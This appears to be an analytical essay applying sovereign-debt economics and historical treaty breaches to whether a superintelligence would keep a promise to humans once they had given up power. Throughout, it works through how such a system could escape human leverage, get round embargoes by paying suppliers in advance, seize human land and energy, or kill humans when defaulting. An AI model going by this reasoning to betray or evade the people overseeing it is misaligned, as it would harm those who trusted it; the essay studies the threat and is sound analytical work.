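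English's evidence shows that some borrowers repay large sums even when creditors have no legal or military means of forcing them to, but why they repay is harder to establish. Ohio, which never defaulted, could still borrow in 1842, though at interest rates as high as 10%, so a good record may have been worth protecting. But Wallis and colleagues say that the crisis badly damaged the credit of every American state, including those that paid. Many states then rewrote their constitutions to make borrowing harder, which would be odd if they had repaid in order to borrow again.

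The debtors also faced shame. American Heritage's *Debts We Never Paid* quotes the English clergyman Sydney Smith, who wrote to a newspaper that he never met a Pennsylvanian at a London dinner without wanting to "seize and divide him". Pennsylvanians had to go on trading and dining with the British. Americans also held about half of the states' debt, and some of them could presumably vote or lobby for repayment. The 1840s are therefore a fairly good test of repayment without sanctions, but they do not separate concern about a reputation for repayment from other motives a debtor might have.

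### Gunboats and foreign tax collectors

Palmerston's restraint was not typical of the decades before 1914. The Ottoman Empire stopped paying its foreign debts in the mid-1870s. From 1881, representatives of its creditors ran an administration that collected several Ottoman taxes, including those on salt and spirits, and used the money to pay bondholders. Egypt suspended payments in 1876 and soon had to accept European control over much of its revenue. British troops occupied the country in 1882.

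Venezuela is the best-known case of a naval sanction. Its president refused to pay foreign debts and claims for damage to foreigners' property, and in December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports. Within about two months, Venezuela agreed to set aside 30% of the customs revenue from its two main ports for its creditors.

These cases show that direct sanctions could be severe enough to make a state pay, though creditor governments sometimes had other motives besides helping bondholders. Britain wanted to protect the Suez Canal as well as the owners of Egyptian bonds. Creditor governments also chose weak targets. Venezuela could not break a blockade by three European navies, while Mississippi had the protection of the rest of the United States. Such sanctions work only if the creditor, or the creditor's protector, is stronger than the debtor, and humans would no longer be stronger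 than the superintelligence when its promise came due.

### Creditors in court

Creditors now sue defaulting states instead of sending warships. According to research that Gelpern and Panizza review, these lawsuits have become more common in recent decades and have made default more expensive. But they seldom produce much money directly. For *Courts as Information Intermediaries*, Blanchard (2018) interviewed investors and lawyers in the sovereign debt market. One lawyer said that Argentina's creditors had pursued it around the world for more than a decade, with some of the best lawyers available, and had recovered very little through the courts. Another called the bonds "essentially unenforceable".

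A New York court order that relied on third parties proved more effective. It barred Argentina from paying the bondholders who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused, and the payments passed through banks that had to obey the court. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with its main opponents in 2016.

Creditors spend years and millions of dollars on judgments that they can rarely collect, and Blanchard argues that they do so because a lawsuit produces information. A court can decide whether a state broke its contract, make it hand over documents and give creditors a place to air evidence of corruption. Other investors and governments may then refuse to deal with the state, which gives it a reason to settle. This would explain why one investor told her that the threat of litigation "does move mountains" even though nobody had been very successful in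 court.

Bolton and colleagues note that many creditors held back from suing in the recent crises in Argentina, Venezuela and Lebanon, even though the first to win can seize whatever assets there are. They still think that economists exaggerate the protection immunity gives, because there would be far less litigation if suing were pointless. Whether or not they are right, the courts' power over a state comes largely from other parties that the state wants to deal with. Similarly, a judgment against a superintelligence would matter only if the superintelligence depended on somebody who would act on the judgment.

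### What a default costs

If a good name keeps states honest, losing it should be expensive. Economists have looked for the cost in several places.

**Lost access to credit.** In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a state that defaults can never borrow again. In practice, creditors shut a state out immediately after a default, but Gelpern and Panizza cite work by Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris which found that most states can borrow again fairly quickly. The timing depends more on how willing lenders around the world are to lend than on the details of the default.

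**Higher interest.** Researchers usually measure this cost by the *spread*, the extra interest a state pays compared with a very safe borrower. Early results gave little support to the idea that states repay to protect their reputations. Eichengreen and Portes (1986) found only short-lived effects, and later studies by Flandreau and Zumer (2004) and by Borensztein and Panizza (2009) agreed. Özler (1993) found that countries that had defaulted in the 1930s or after the Second World War still paid more in the 1970s, but only slightly.

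Many of these studies recorded default as a yes or no, which puts a state that paid a few months late in the same category as one that wiped out most of its debt. Cruces and Trebesch (2013) instead measured the *haircut*, the share of their claims' value that creditors lost. If a creditor must exchange a bond worth 100 for one worth 60, the haircut is 40%, a little above the average they found. As Fourakis (2025) summarizes their result in *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation*, the effect on spreads soon fell to zero after a small or average haircut but lasted up to seven years after a large one.

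This is the best evidence that lenders punish bad behaviour, or at least remember it, but it doesn't show that the punishment is large enough to deter default. Suppose a state owes 100, imposes a 40% haircut and saves 40. If it then borrows 50 and pays an extra 2 percentage points of interest for seven years, the penalty comes to 7. These numbers are invented, but the penalty would have to be several times larger to outweigh the gain.

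**Lower output.** Comparisons across countries suggest that a default reduces growth by about 2 percentage points in the short run and leaves the economy smaller for a long time. But countries often default because their economies are already collapsing. Levy Yeyati and Panizza (2011) used quarterly figures instead of annual ones and found that output fell before the default and began to grow again after the quarter of the default. The default may therefore have caused less of the damage than annual figures suggest.

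**Lost trade.** Economists disagree about whether creditor countries retaliate. Blanchard notes that Reinhart and Rogoff regard the threat to trade as a major reason to repay, while Tomz found little evidence of trade sanctions against defaulters. Trade might also suffer without retaliation. Arteta and Hale (2008) found that private companies lose access to foreign credit after their government defaults, and Mendoza and Yue (2012) suggest that companies then struggle to import the materials they need.

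Colombia was supposedly the only large Latin American country that did not default in the 1980s, but Caselli and colleagues (2021) found that it rescheduled its debts much as its neighbours did, with large losses for its banks, while presenting the deals as voluntary. Its apparently better record should have earned it a better reputation than its neighbours, yet they found that it got no lasting benefit. This may be because its lenders knew about the rescheduling.

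Newer work has also weakened Tomz and Wright's evidence that many states default in good times. Panizza, who estimated the trend in output differently, found that output averaged about 7% below trend during a default and that only 19% of defaults happened in good times, so most defaulters were apparently in real trouble.

### What economists now believe

Bolton and colleagues conclude that the damage default does to a government's reputation tends to be short-lived. Their review opens by quoting Rogoff, who wrote in 2022 that models built on Eaton and Gersovitz's account of reputation have "limited practical relevance". Most current models instead assume that default directly reduces output, but nobody has established what causes the loss. Gelpern and Panizza think the most promising explanation is that a government's default spreads to the country's own banks and companies. If a country's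 banks own many of its government's bonds, the government cannot default without damaging the banks, even if no creditor punishes it.

Domestic politics may also help explain why governments don't default and save the money, as Bulow and Rogoff proposed they could. In a model by Amador (2012), rival parties take turns in power. A government that saved after defaulting would leave the savings for its opponents to spend, so it prefers to keep its access to loans. In Acharya and Rajan (2013), short-sighted politicians also keep paying old debts, as long as new loans bring in more than the payments cost. These reasons to repay might not apply to a superintelligence with stable goals and no elections to lose.

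Some states do save, but without defaulting first. Bolton and colleagues report that fast-growing countries tend to pay down their foreign public debt and build up foreign assets. These countries usually pay, which is mildly encouraging, but a growing country that trades with the whole world has plenty to lose besides its credit.

Governments sometimes keep paying long after default would make sense. Economists have long complained that states restructure their debts too late, after years of austerity that fail to solve the problem. Governments may delay to prove that they are not defaulting by choice, or because their leaders are gambling on a recovery that would keep them in office. Ukraine kept paying its foreign bondholders in the spring of 2022, during Russia's invasion.

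### Why recent defaulters have poor reputations

Countries pay higher spreads after a default, and Fourakis asks why. The default may have ruined the country's reputation. Or the country may already have had a bad reputation, which made new loans so expensive that it had to default. Or it may have lost its reputation before the default by borrowing too much. All three explanations would produce the same pattern of past default and high interest.

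Fourakis defines reputation as lenders' belief about whether a government is "responsible" or "irresponsible", something only the government knows for certain. To see how lenders form this belief, he uses forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the prices of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. When a government ran an unexpectedly large deficit, investors thought it more likely to default in future years. This is partly because a larger deficit means more debt, but the effect remained after he allowed for the expected debt, which suggests that investors had also learned something about the government itself.

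He then builds a model in which borrowing, default and renegotiation can all reveal a government's type, and sets it up to reproduce the spreads that Cruces and Trebesch found. An irresponsible government sometimes imitates a responsible one while its debts are low, because lenders offer it better terms if it does. As the debt grows, the imitation becomes too expensive, so the government stops, borrows rapidly and eventually defaults. By then lenders already know its type, so they learn little from the default itself.

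Concern for reputation still has a strong effect in the model, but mostly through borrowing. Responsible governments borrow about a quarter less than they would if lenders could see their type, and default less than a fifth as often. These figures depend on the assumption that there are two types of government, which differ in patience and in how much a default costs them. Fourakis also uses the model to infer a country's reputation from its borrowing, and this inferred reputation helps explain the country's actual interest rates. That is a partial check on the model, because he did not fit it to that relationship.

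If he is right, lenders to states get a warning, because they can watch a government's borrowing from year to year and stop lending when it starts to run up debt. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence, however, would hand over nearly everything at once. A superintelligence that meant to break its promise would also have good reason to behave responsibly beforehand, much as the irresponsible government does while its debts are low.

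The lenders in all these studies also survive the default. Over two centuries of sovereign lending, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch found that creditors lost 44% on average when states restructured their debts, but earned about 4% a year more on foreign government bonds overall than on British and American ones. Creditors collected high interest from the states that repaid, which more than covered their losses on the others. Humans who had given up their power to a superintelligence could not recover a loss in this way, and might be unable to refuse another bargain with it.

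### Promises to nations that had lost the power to resist

Treaties between the United States and Native American nations resemble a bargain between humans and a superintelligence in a way that bonds do not. A Native nation often gave up land or stopped fighting at the start, in return for promises that were supposed to last for generations. By the time it needed the United States to keep those promises, it could no longer go to war if the United States refused.

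The United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie in 1868, after a war in which the Lakota and their allies had made the army's forts along the Bozeman Trail too difficult to hold. It agreed to abandon the forts, to set aside a large reservation for the Sioux that included the Black Hills, and to take none of this land without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. In return, the Sioux agreed to stop fighting and to let railways cross the plains.

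In 1874, an army expedition led by George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The government first tried to keep miners out, then offered to buy the land. When the Sioux wouldn't sell, President Grant quietly decided in November 1875 that the army would stop turning miners away. War followed in 1876. By then the buffalo herds were shrinking, and many Sioux depended on government rations. In August 1876, Congress voted to cut off the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, but Congress took the land in February 1877.

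In the earlier inequality, the gold increased the United States' gain from breaking its promise, just as the Sioux were losing their ability to punish it. The United States also wanted little from them in the future except more land, so their trust was worth little to it. In 1980, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation, which with a century of interest came to more than $100 million. The Sioux nations refused the money because they wanted the land. The government eventually recognized a debt, but its own courts decided how much it owed and in what form.

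The United States has kept part of an older treaty much better. In November 1794, at Canandaigua in New York, it made peace with the Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, because it feared they would join a war it was fighting further west. Its enemy there, a confederacy of Native nations, had destroyed an American army three years before. The United States recognized the Six Nations' lands, promised not to disturb them, and agreed to provide goods worth $4,500 every year.

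The government still makes the yearly payment, much of it in cloth, more than 230 years later. Fear of war cannot explain this, because the danger that led to the promise disappeared long ago. But the payment costs almost nothing, and inflation has made it cheaper with every generation. The promise about land has not been kept as well. New York State acquired most of the Oneidas' remaining land in the decades after the treaty, and in the 1960s the federal Kinzua Dam flooded about 10,000 acres that belonged to the Senecas.

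These two examples show that a much stronger party may honour a small promise for centuries, and may break a large one within ten years when the other side has something it wants. This would be worrying for humans if a superintelligence had promised them something it also wanted, such as land or energy. Two examples cannot show how often the United States kept its word, since it ratified more than 350 treaties with Native nations.

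The United States also had equals. In 1794 British troops still held forts on its side of the northern frontier. It later had courts that could hear a claim and voters who might be ashamed of a broken promise. But when the Senecas sued to stop the dam, federal judges ruled in 1958 that Congress could override the treaty, and the Senecas had no higher power to take the case to.

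## The argument applied to a superintelligence, and what self-sufficiency means

After a bargain with a superintelligence, humans could be as powerless as the Sioux were in 1877. Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning about debtor states suggests an argument, with four premises, that the superintelligence would then break its promise.

1. Humans cannot punish the superintelligence or hold anything that it would lose. They can only refuse to deal with it again.
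2. Nothing else that the superintelligence values depends on keeping its word to humans.
3. Whatever later dealings with humans would bring, the superintelligence can provide for itself at no more than the cost of paying.
4. The superintelligence keeps a promise only if doing so serves its other aims.

If all four are true, the superintelligence will not pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend versions of premises 1 and 4 in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. They see no way for humans to punish a superintelligence, and doubt it would value promise-keeping for its own sake. They also mention people who rose to power and then betrayed the backers they no longer needed. Premise 3 is a more exact way of saying that the superintelligence no longer needs its backers.

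### Why the conclusion follows

Let *R* be what the superintelligence would give up by keeping its promise. Let *C* be what it would give up to provide for itself everything it would otherwise get from later dealings with humans.

If the superintelligence breaks the promise, it saves *R*. Humans respond by refusing to deal with it, which is all they can do under premise 1. Under premise 2, it loses nothing anywhere else. It then spends *C* to replace what humans would have provided. Its net gain is *R* − *C*, which cannot be negative if premise 3 is true.

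If *R* is 100 and *C* is 60, the superintelligence gains 40 by breaking its promise. If both are 100, breaking the promise leaves it no better or worse off. It still breaks the promise, because keeping it wouldn't help its other aims.

Critics could reject premise 1 because humans might keep some hold over the superintelligence, premise 2 because it might want the trust of someone other than humans, or premise 4 because it might value honesty. Premise 3 is closest to Bulow and Rogoff's theorem. They proved it for a country by showing that the country can replace its lenders using the money it refuses to repay. Their proof relies on a market of investors who will take the country's deposits. There may be no such market for what humans could offer a superintelligence, so premise 3 needs separate support.

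It is also more likely to be true of a large promise than of a small one. Shrinking the agreement doesn't help Bulow and Rogoff's lenders, because lenders who collect less also insure less. Human help, however, need not shrink with the promise. If *C* is 60, the superintelligence will break a promise to give up 100 but keep a promise to give up 50. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it would not give up even small quantities of resources to keep its word. That follows from this argument only if *C* is close to zero.

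*C* can be nonzero even if a superintelligence is better than humans at every task. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she cannot operate while she types. A superintelligence with a limited number of machines might gain from human work too, but never by more than that work is worth. Suppose humans add 20 units a year to its output and it has promised them 1% of the total. While it produces 1,000 units a year, it owes them 10, so it gains by keeping them working. Once it produces a million, it owes them 10,000 for work that still adds only 20.

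### Three kinds of independence

When people say that a superintelligence would need nobody, they could mean that it can insure itself, so that its own savings cover future needs and bad luck. They could also mean that it is self-sufficient and can produce everything it needs, or that it is immune from punishment, so that nobody can harm it for breaking its word.

Bulow and Rogoff's country can insure itself and is immune from punishment, but it is far from self-sufficient. After it defaults, it no longer needs anyone to trust it, but it still buys foreign goods and holds foreign assets. Three imaginary systems show other ways to have some of these kinds of independence without the rest.

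| Borrower | Can insure itself | Self-sufficient | Immune from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulow and Rogoff's country | Yes | No | Yes |
| A system that needs human-run chip plants for three more years | Partly, by stockpiling chips | No | Yes, unless an embargo counts |
| A system that makes everything but faces a rare disaster | No | Yes | Yes |
| A system that needs nothing but that humans can switch off | Yes | Yes | No |

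Suppose that humans deliver chips worth 10 to a superintelligence at the end of each of the next three years, after which it can make its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three deliveries are worth 24.4 to it today. After the first delivery, the remaining two are worth 17.1. After the second, the last is worth 9, and after the third nothing is left. At each date, the system would give up at most that amount to keep the chips coming. Its earlier need for chips therefore gives it no reason to keep a promise that falls due in the fourth year.

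Even during the three years, humans would have to act together in refusing to sell to a system that had broken its promise. The system could offer to pay for each delivery in advance, so the owner of a chip plant would not have to trust it, and one willing seller might be enough to supply it. If humans did all refuse, Bulow and Rogoff would call this a direct sanction, because it interferes with trade. A system that kept its promise would then be doing so to avoid an embargo, and its reputation for repayment would still be worth nothing to it.

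A self-sufficient system can still have a reason to keep its word. Suppose a system makes everything it uses, but a solar storm could one day wreck its electronics, and humans could help rebuild them. If the chance of a storm is 1 in 1,000 each year and the help would be worth 10,000, access to that help is worth an average of 10 a year. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 990 to keep that access.

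Premise 3 then depends on whether the system could protect itself for less. If it could build and maintain a shielded store of spare parts for 300, it would break any promise that cost more than 300. But if the parts decayed, and it had to spend 50 a year replacing them while it waited for a storm that might be centuries away, human help would be much cheaper.

A system that has everything it needs, but that humans can still switch off, satisfies premise 3 but not premise 1. It will give up resources to avoid being shut down, whether or not anyone thinks it is honest. Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, make a similar point about Bulow and Rogoff's model of creditors who can disrupt a country's trade. The country in effect pays the creditors protection money, and it would pay the same amount if they had always had that power and had never lent it anything.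 Humans with an off-switch could likewise demand resources without first striking a bargain.

### When savings cannot replace insurance

The rare disaster resembles the case of a country that cannot fully replace its lenders' insurance after a default. In *Sovereign Debt: Forgiving and Forgetting Reconsidered*, Pesendorfer (1992) shows that the prospect of losing this insurance can deter a patient country from defaulting, even if it can still keep money in a Swiss bank.

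The grain exporter that wanted to receive 22 if the price of grain fell shows how this can happen. Suppose nobody sells that contract. The exporter can buy bonds that cost 10 and pay 11 a year later. It can also trade shares in a grain company, which cost 10 and pay 22 if the price stays high and nothing if it falls. To get its insurance, it buys two bonds and sells one share short. The short sale brings in 10 now, and the exporter owes whatever the share pays later. If the price falls, it collects 22 from the bonds and owes nothing. If the price stays high, it uses the 22 from the bonds to pay what it owes on the share. Pesendorfer does not let a defaulter owe anything on any asset, so an exporter that had defaulted could not sell the share short and would lose its insurance.

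*Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks* (Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, 2017) considers a milder punishment, in which a defaulter can sell assets short as long as its portfolio as a whole never leaves it owing money. The exporter could then keep its insurance, because its bonds cover the share.

Under this milder rule, the threat of losing insurance can still support some debt, but only if the insurance would be too expensive to replace. When a country cannot sell a claim on its future income, market prices set only a lowest and a highest possible value for that income. Lenders will lend no more than the lowest value. The highest is what it could cost to guarantee the same resources without borrowing. If it is finite, the country can afford to replace its insurance and, given one further technical condition, reputation supports no debt. If it is infinite, the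 country may prefer to repay its debt. This can happen when a country would have to hold assets through a long period of falling value before it needed them, much like the system with the decaying spare parts.

Imperfect insurance alone is not enough, though. According to Bloise and colleagues, Auclert and Rognlie extend Bulow and Rogoff's result to a country whose only asset is a safe bond that pays a constant, positive interest rate.

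A country could default and then manage with only a bank account. Suppose its debt never exceeds 20, the interest rate is 5%, and it defaults when it owes the full 20. Its balance goes from −20 to zero. From then on it makes the same deposits and withdrawals as it would have under the old agreement, so its balance is always 20 higher than it would have been. When it would have owed 15, for example, it has 5 in the bank. It never needs to borrow, and it has about 1 more to spend each year because it no longer owes interest on the 20.

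A superintelligence could do the same with any store that kept its value. Human help would matter mainly in a disaster that also ruined its stores, or in one it could prepare for only with things that decay.

### What happens without a safe banker

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults relies on courts to make bankers return its savings, though it could also stockpile precious metals and foreign currency.

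Kletzer and Wright's model has no safe banker. No borrower or lender can commit to a future payment, no court enforces anything, and nobody can store the only good. One party, the borrower, has an income that rises and falls. The others have steady incomes and can help it through bad years. Each party pays only when it expects to gain more from continuing the relationship than from keeping the payment.

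In the earlier example, a country earned 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and it paid its lenders 20 in good years and received 20 in bad ones. The lenders made nothing on average, so they would not have paid in bad years without a court to compel them. Now suppose the country pays one lender 10 in good years and receives 9 in bad ones, and that the country and the lender both have a discount factor of 0.95.

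- In a good year, the country could keep the 10. Measured by the logarithm of spending, this would bring it a gain of 0.087, but it would lose future insurance worth 0.186.
- In a bad year, the lender could keep the 9. But it makes 0.5 a year on average from the agreement, and those future gains are worth 9.5 to it today.

So both pay. If the discount factor were 0.9, the lender's future gains would be worth only 4.5, so it would keep the 9. The country would foresee this and never make the first payment. Kletzer and Wright prove that some agreement of this kind is possible whenever the parties are patient enough.

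The usual threat, never to deal with a defaulter again, is weak because carrying it out would also end the lender's own profits, so both sides have reason to forget the default and start afresh. In Kletzer and Wright's model, the lender instead stops paying until the borrower makes a payment large enough to give the lender the whole benefit of starting again. The lender has no reason to relent, because no other new agreement would be better for it.

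A rival lender might still offer the defaulter easier terms. Kletzer and Wright answer with a rule they call "cheat the cheater". Suppose a rival gives the defaulter 9 in a bad year and expects 10 back in the next good year. When that year comes, the first lender offers to take the defaulter back for a payment of only 8. The defaulter accepts, and the rival gets nothing. Rivals expect this, so they don't lend to the defaulter. Kletzer and Wright cite evidence that Maghribi traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean treated cheats this way.

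The defaulter cannot escape by opening a bank account either, because a banker who cannot commit to repaying the deposit would keep it. Reputation can therefore support lending, as long as savers are as exposed to broken promises as lenders are.

This is less encouraging for humans than it first appears. A superintelligence that could store wealth as machines and energy, and guard it, would not need anybody's promise to return its savings. Kletzer and Wright also assume that nobody can profit by taking another party's goods by force, but a superintelligence might be able to take whatever humans withheld. "Cheat the cheater" deters only partners who give something first and wait to be paid. It would not stop the owner of a chip plant from selling to the system for payment in advance.

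Kletzer and Wright's model also shows a problem with the help that humans could offer after a solar storm, which is that they cannot commit to giving it. Once the superintelligence was damaged, humans might prefer to leave it damaged. The superintelligence would therefore have reason to value their help at less than 10,000, and so to give up less than 990 to keep it.

How well the superintelligence could meet its future needs from its own stores depends on what it stored. The country with the bank account came out ahead because its savings earned interest while the needs they had to cover stayed the same. If the superintelligence's needs grew by 3% a year and its stores by only 2%, it would have to keep adding to them. Machines that build more machines could probably keep up, but batteries that lose charge or chips that go out of date might not, and human help would then be worth more.

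### Debt that the borrower never pays off

In Hellwig and Lorenzoni's *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (2009), a defaulter can still save, and its only punishment is that it can never borrow again. Debt can survive in their model if borrowers can roll it over forever, paying off each loan with a new one. An earlier draft, *Bubbles and Private Liquidity* (2003), gives the condition in simple terms: the interest rate must be lower than the economy's growth rate.

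Suppose a country earns 1,000 and owes 100, the interest rate is 2%, and its income grows by 3% a year. Next year it owes 102 and earns 1,030. If lenders will let it owe a tenth of its income, it can borrow 103, pay off the 102 and spend the remaining 1. It can do this every year. It never pays its lenders anything out of its own income, so it has nothing to gain by defaulting.

Saving could not replace this arrangement cheaply. The country's savings would have to grow by 3% a year to match the growth in what it could have borrowed. The bank would pay only 2%, so the country would have to make up the difference every year.

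People hold such debt only because they expect others to take it over from them, so economists call it a *bubble*. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that it leads to the same outcomes as government debt not backed by taxes.

Kocherlakota (2022) proves that when interest rates vary, the rate to compare with growth is the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in the infinitely distant future. This yield is lower than the average short-term rate, so borrowers can roll over debt in more cases than the average would suggest. For example, suppose the interest rate will be either 1% for ever or 5% for ever, with equal probability. The average is 3%, but a bond that pays out in a hundred years yields only about 1.7%, and the yield approaches 1% for later payment dates. An economy that grew by 2% a year could then support rolled-over debt even though the average interest rate was higher than its growth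 rate.

Rollover would do little for humans even if a superintelligence took part in it. Each lender is repaid with money from new lenders, so lenders as a group never receive more than they put in. In the bargain, humans give up their power once and want a net gain in return. They have no second loan of the same kind to make, and if they did, the superintelligence would just be giving them back their own resources.

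The interest rate may not stay low enough either. Bloise and colleagues cite a result by Santos and Woodford about economies in which people can trade assets that pay at least a fixed share of all income forever. If the interest rate stayed below the growth rate, these assets would have infinite prices, which is impossible, so interest has to be high enough to rule out endless rollover of debt. Machines and energy sources could well be such assets in an economy where machines did most of the work.

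### How the bargain changes the borrower and the lender

A sovereign loan rarely frees a state from needing other countries. The government in Cole and Kehoe's model could do without lenders after its first project, but it still needed a banker. In a bargain between humans and a superintelligence, what humans lend may make the superintelligence independent of them. Suppose a system that needs human-run chip plants asks for permission to build its own. It still depends on humans when it signs the agreement, but that dependence ends because they let it build the plants.

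Premise 3 can therefore be false when humans lend but become true by the time the debt falls due. If humans judged the system's future conduct by its present needs, they would be relying on a motive that their loan was about to remove. They could ask for some of what they are owed early, while the system still needed them. But they mostly want lasting protection, and nearly all of that falls due later.

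A default can also destroy the lender. A state that stops paying keeps the money it owed but cannot also take its lenders' other property, whereas a superintelligence might. If keeping its promise meant giving up resources worth 100 to it, and humans held land and energy worth another 50, it could gain 150 by breaking its word and taking what they had. It would then come out ahead even if replacing everything humans did for it took resources worth 140.

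If a superintelligence killed all humans, nobody would be left to refuse it anything. If it still needed their help, it would have a reason to keep them alive. But it would have less reason to keep a promise to them, because keeping people alive can take far fewer resources. The system that needed chips could protect the people who ran the plants, and their suppliers, for three years and give everyone else nothing.

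## Other relationships that a broken promise would damage

Premise 2 holds that nothing else the superintelligence values depends on keeping its word to humans. The equivalent claim about states is often false. The United States might honour a fishing treaty with Canada even if it became expensive, because breaking it could make Japan doubt an American promise of military help. Cole and Kehoe (1994) use this example in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, a reply to Bulow and Rogoff.

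Cole and Kehoe accept that a reputation for repaying loans cannot support lending if a defaulter can save. But they think a government with a wider reputation might still repay, because it would lose the trust of people who had never lent to it if it defaulted. They call this a *reputation spillover*. Bulow and Rogoff had left this possibility open, and Cole and Kehoe work out which other relationships would be valuable enough to make a government repay.

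### Relationships that run out

A second loan does not give the government a reason to repay. Suppose the government with the investment project has another project just like it, funded by bankers in a different country, and both groups of bankers will stop lending if it cheats either of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, defaulting on one loan and saving the money left the government 1.11 better off. It can now default on both loans, fund both projects itself and gain 2.22, so losing both sources of credit does not deter it.

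Some relationships unrelated to lending fail as well. Cole and Kehoe imagine two countries that pump oil from the same underground pool. In each period, a country can pump slowly and take one barrel, or pump fast and take two. If the two countries together pump more than two barrels, they waste some of the oil, say a fifth.

With four barrels left, both countries do better if they both pump slowly. Each then gets one barrel now and one next period, which together are worth 1.9 barrels today. If both pump fast, each gets only 1.6. But when two barrels are left, a country that pumps fast while its neighbour pumps slowly gets two-thirds of the oil, or 1.07 barrels after waste, instead of the 1 barrel it would get by pumping slowly too. So both countries will cheat at the end. Because each expects the other to cheat at the end whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the period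 before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Linking the oil to a loan changes nothing. The government will cheat on both in the last period with oil, so bankers won't make a loan that falls due then. The government then has nothing to protect by keeping its promises in the period before, so bankers won't make an earlier loan either.

The shared pool offers *passing benefits*, meaning that the value of staying on good terms falls to zero in finite time. Building a single space station together also offers passing benefits. A relationship has *lasting benefits* if that value never runs out.

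The rule that temporary benefits cannot support a loan has exceptions. Cole and Kehoe mention Loury's finding that countries sharing two separate oil fields can sometimes cooperate, even though both fields will run dry. A relationship with a known end can also support a loan if it ends in a situation with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, because the other side can then punish a default by settling on the bad one.

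A superintelligence that needs human-run chip plants for three more years gets only temporary benefits from them. If humans deliver chips before being paid, it has no reason to pay for the last delivery, so they should not make it. With no later delivery to lose, it then has no reason to pay for the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

### A relationship that lasts

Cole and Kehoe's example of lasting benefits is a workforce. In every period, the government can hire *N* workers, each of whom produces *A*. A worker could earn *w* elsewhere, so the government has to promise her at least that much. It pays her after she has done the work, so she has to trust it. If it pays, it gains *A* − *w* from each worker in every period. It cannot replace this gain with savings, because the work takes skills that only the workers have.

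Suppose that bankers and workers all refuse to deal with a government that has broken either kind of contract. If the government is going to cheat anybody, it should then cheat everybody at once. It would keep the repayment *R* and the wages *wN*, but lose (*A* − *w*)*N* in every later period. With a discount factor δ, it does at least as well by paying if

*R* + *wN* ≤ δ(*A* − *w*)*N*/(1 − δ).

Let *A* be 1.5, *w* be 1 and δ be 0.9. The right-hand side is then 4.5*N*. Wages account for *N* of this, which leaves 3.5*N* to support a loan. The repayment of 1.11 is therefore safe if *N* is at least 0.32. (*N* measures the workforce on the same scale as the investment project, so it need not be a whole number.)

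The government can still save as much as it likes after a default, which was enough to rule out all lending when it dealt only with bankers. Patience also matters again, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the government's relationship with its workforce would support a repayment of 48.5*N*.

For a superintelligence, *N* can stand for how much it still gains from human work. If it made its promise to the same people who do that work, the inequality also tests premise 3, because their work is then one of the things it would have to replace.

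As with the chip plants, a superintelligence could get round the workers' distrust by paying them in advance.

### What happens if the gain shrinks

Now suppose that *N* falls by 20% every period because machines take over more of the work. Each period's gain is 0.8 times the previous one, and after discounting, its value today is 0.72 times that of the previous one. The later gains add up to 0.5*N* × 0.72/0.28, or about 1.29*N*, down from 4.5*N*. After wages, 0.29*N* is left. A government with an *N* of 1 could not get the loan, because it would owe 1.11 and could repay at most 0.29.

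The next table repeats the calculation for slower declines.

| Fall in *N* each period | Largest repayment it supports | *N* needed to support 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5*N* | 0.32 |
| 5% | 1.95*N* | 0.57 |
| 10% | 1.13*N* | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.29*N* | 3.89 |

If *N* falls by more than about 26% a period, the workforce supports no loan. The government would even rather withhold the workers' wages and lose their help than pay them.

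A more patient borrower would not be much more reliable. When *N* falls by 20% a period, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the supported repayment only from 0.29*N* to 0.90*N*, and no discount factor below 1 would raise it to *N*. A superintelligence might be extremely patient, but that would make it trustworthy only if its gains from human work lasted.

The repayment that *N* can support also depends on its value when the debt falls due. If *N* is 1 when a superintelligence makes a promise and falls by 20% each period, it will be about 0.11 after ten periods and would then support a repayment of only 0.03.

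### Whether human work will stay worth buying

The argument that *N* will last relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a surgeon can gain by employing a typist even if she types faster herself. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people do. People are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialize and trade. The post also predicts that people will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on goods and services other people produce. That prediction may be reasonable for the next few years, but it would not hold after a bargain in which humans had given up control.

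Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* offers a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on who owns the machines. It argues that computing power will stay scarce because chips are approaching physical limits. The features on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and a transistor gate cannot be narrower than a carbon atom, at 0.34 nanometres. By Econlib's estimate, density can therefore improve only 140-fold. Computing also needs land and electricity, and as it gets cheaper, people find new uses for it, which keeps it in demand.

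The 140-fold figure is probably too low, because it compares widths. If chipmakers could shrink components by that ratio in both length and width, they could fit almost 20,000 times as many on a chip. A limit on how small chips can get also doesn't limit how many a superintelligence could build. But Econlib's argument depends only on the weaker claim that computing power will always have some other valuable use, and that seems likely.

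*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what people would earn if computers could do all economically valuable work. Computers would take over everything that growth depends on, but might leave some less essential work entirely to people. Wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a system could do an accountant's job with computing power that would earn 40 a year elsewhere, the accountant would earn about 40 a year.

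People might always have paid work, but this would not necessarily give the superintelligence a reason to keep its promises. If it pays an accountant 40 and saves computing power worth 40, it gains nothing by employing her. In Cole and Kehoe's inequality, *A* and *w* would be equal, so even a large workforce would not support any debt. The superintelligence would gain only if it could pay people less than their work was worth to it, as the only employer in a town sometimes can. Low wages would be bad for the workers, but they would give the superintelligence more to lose by breaking its promises.

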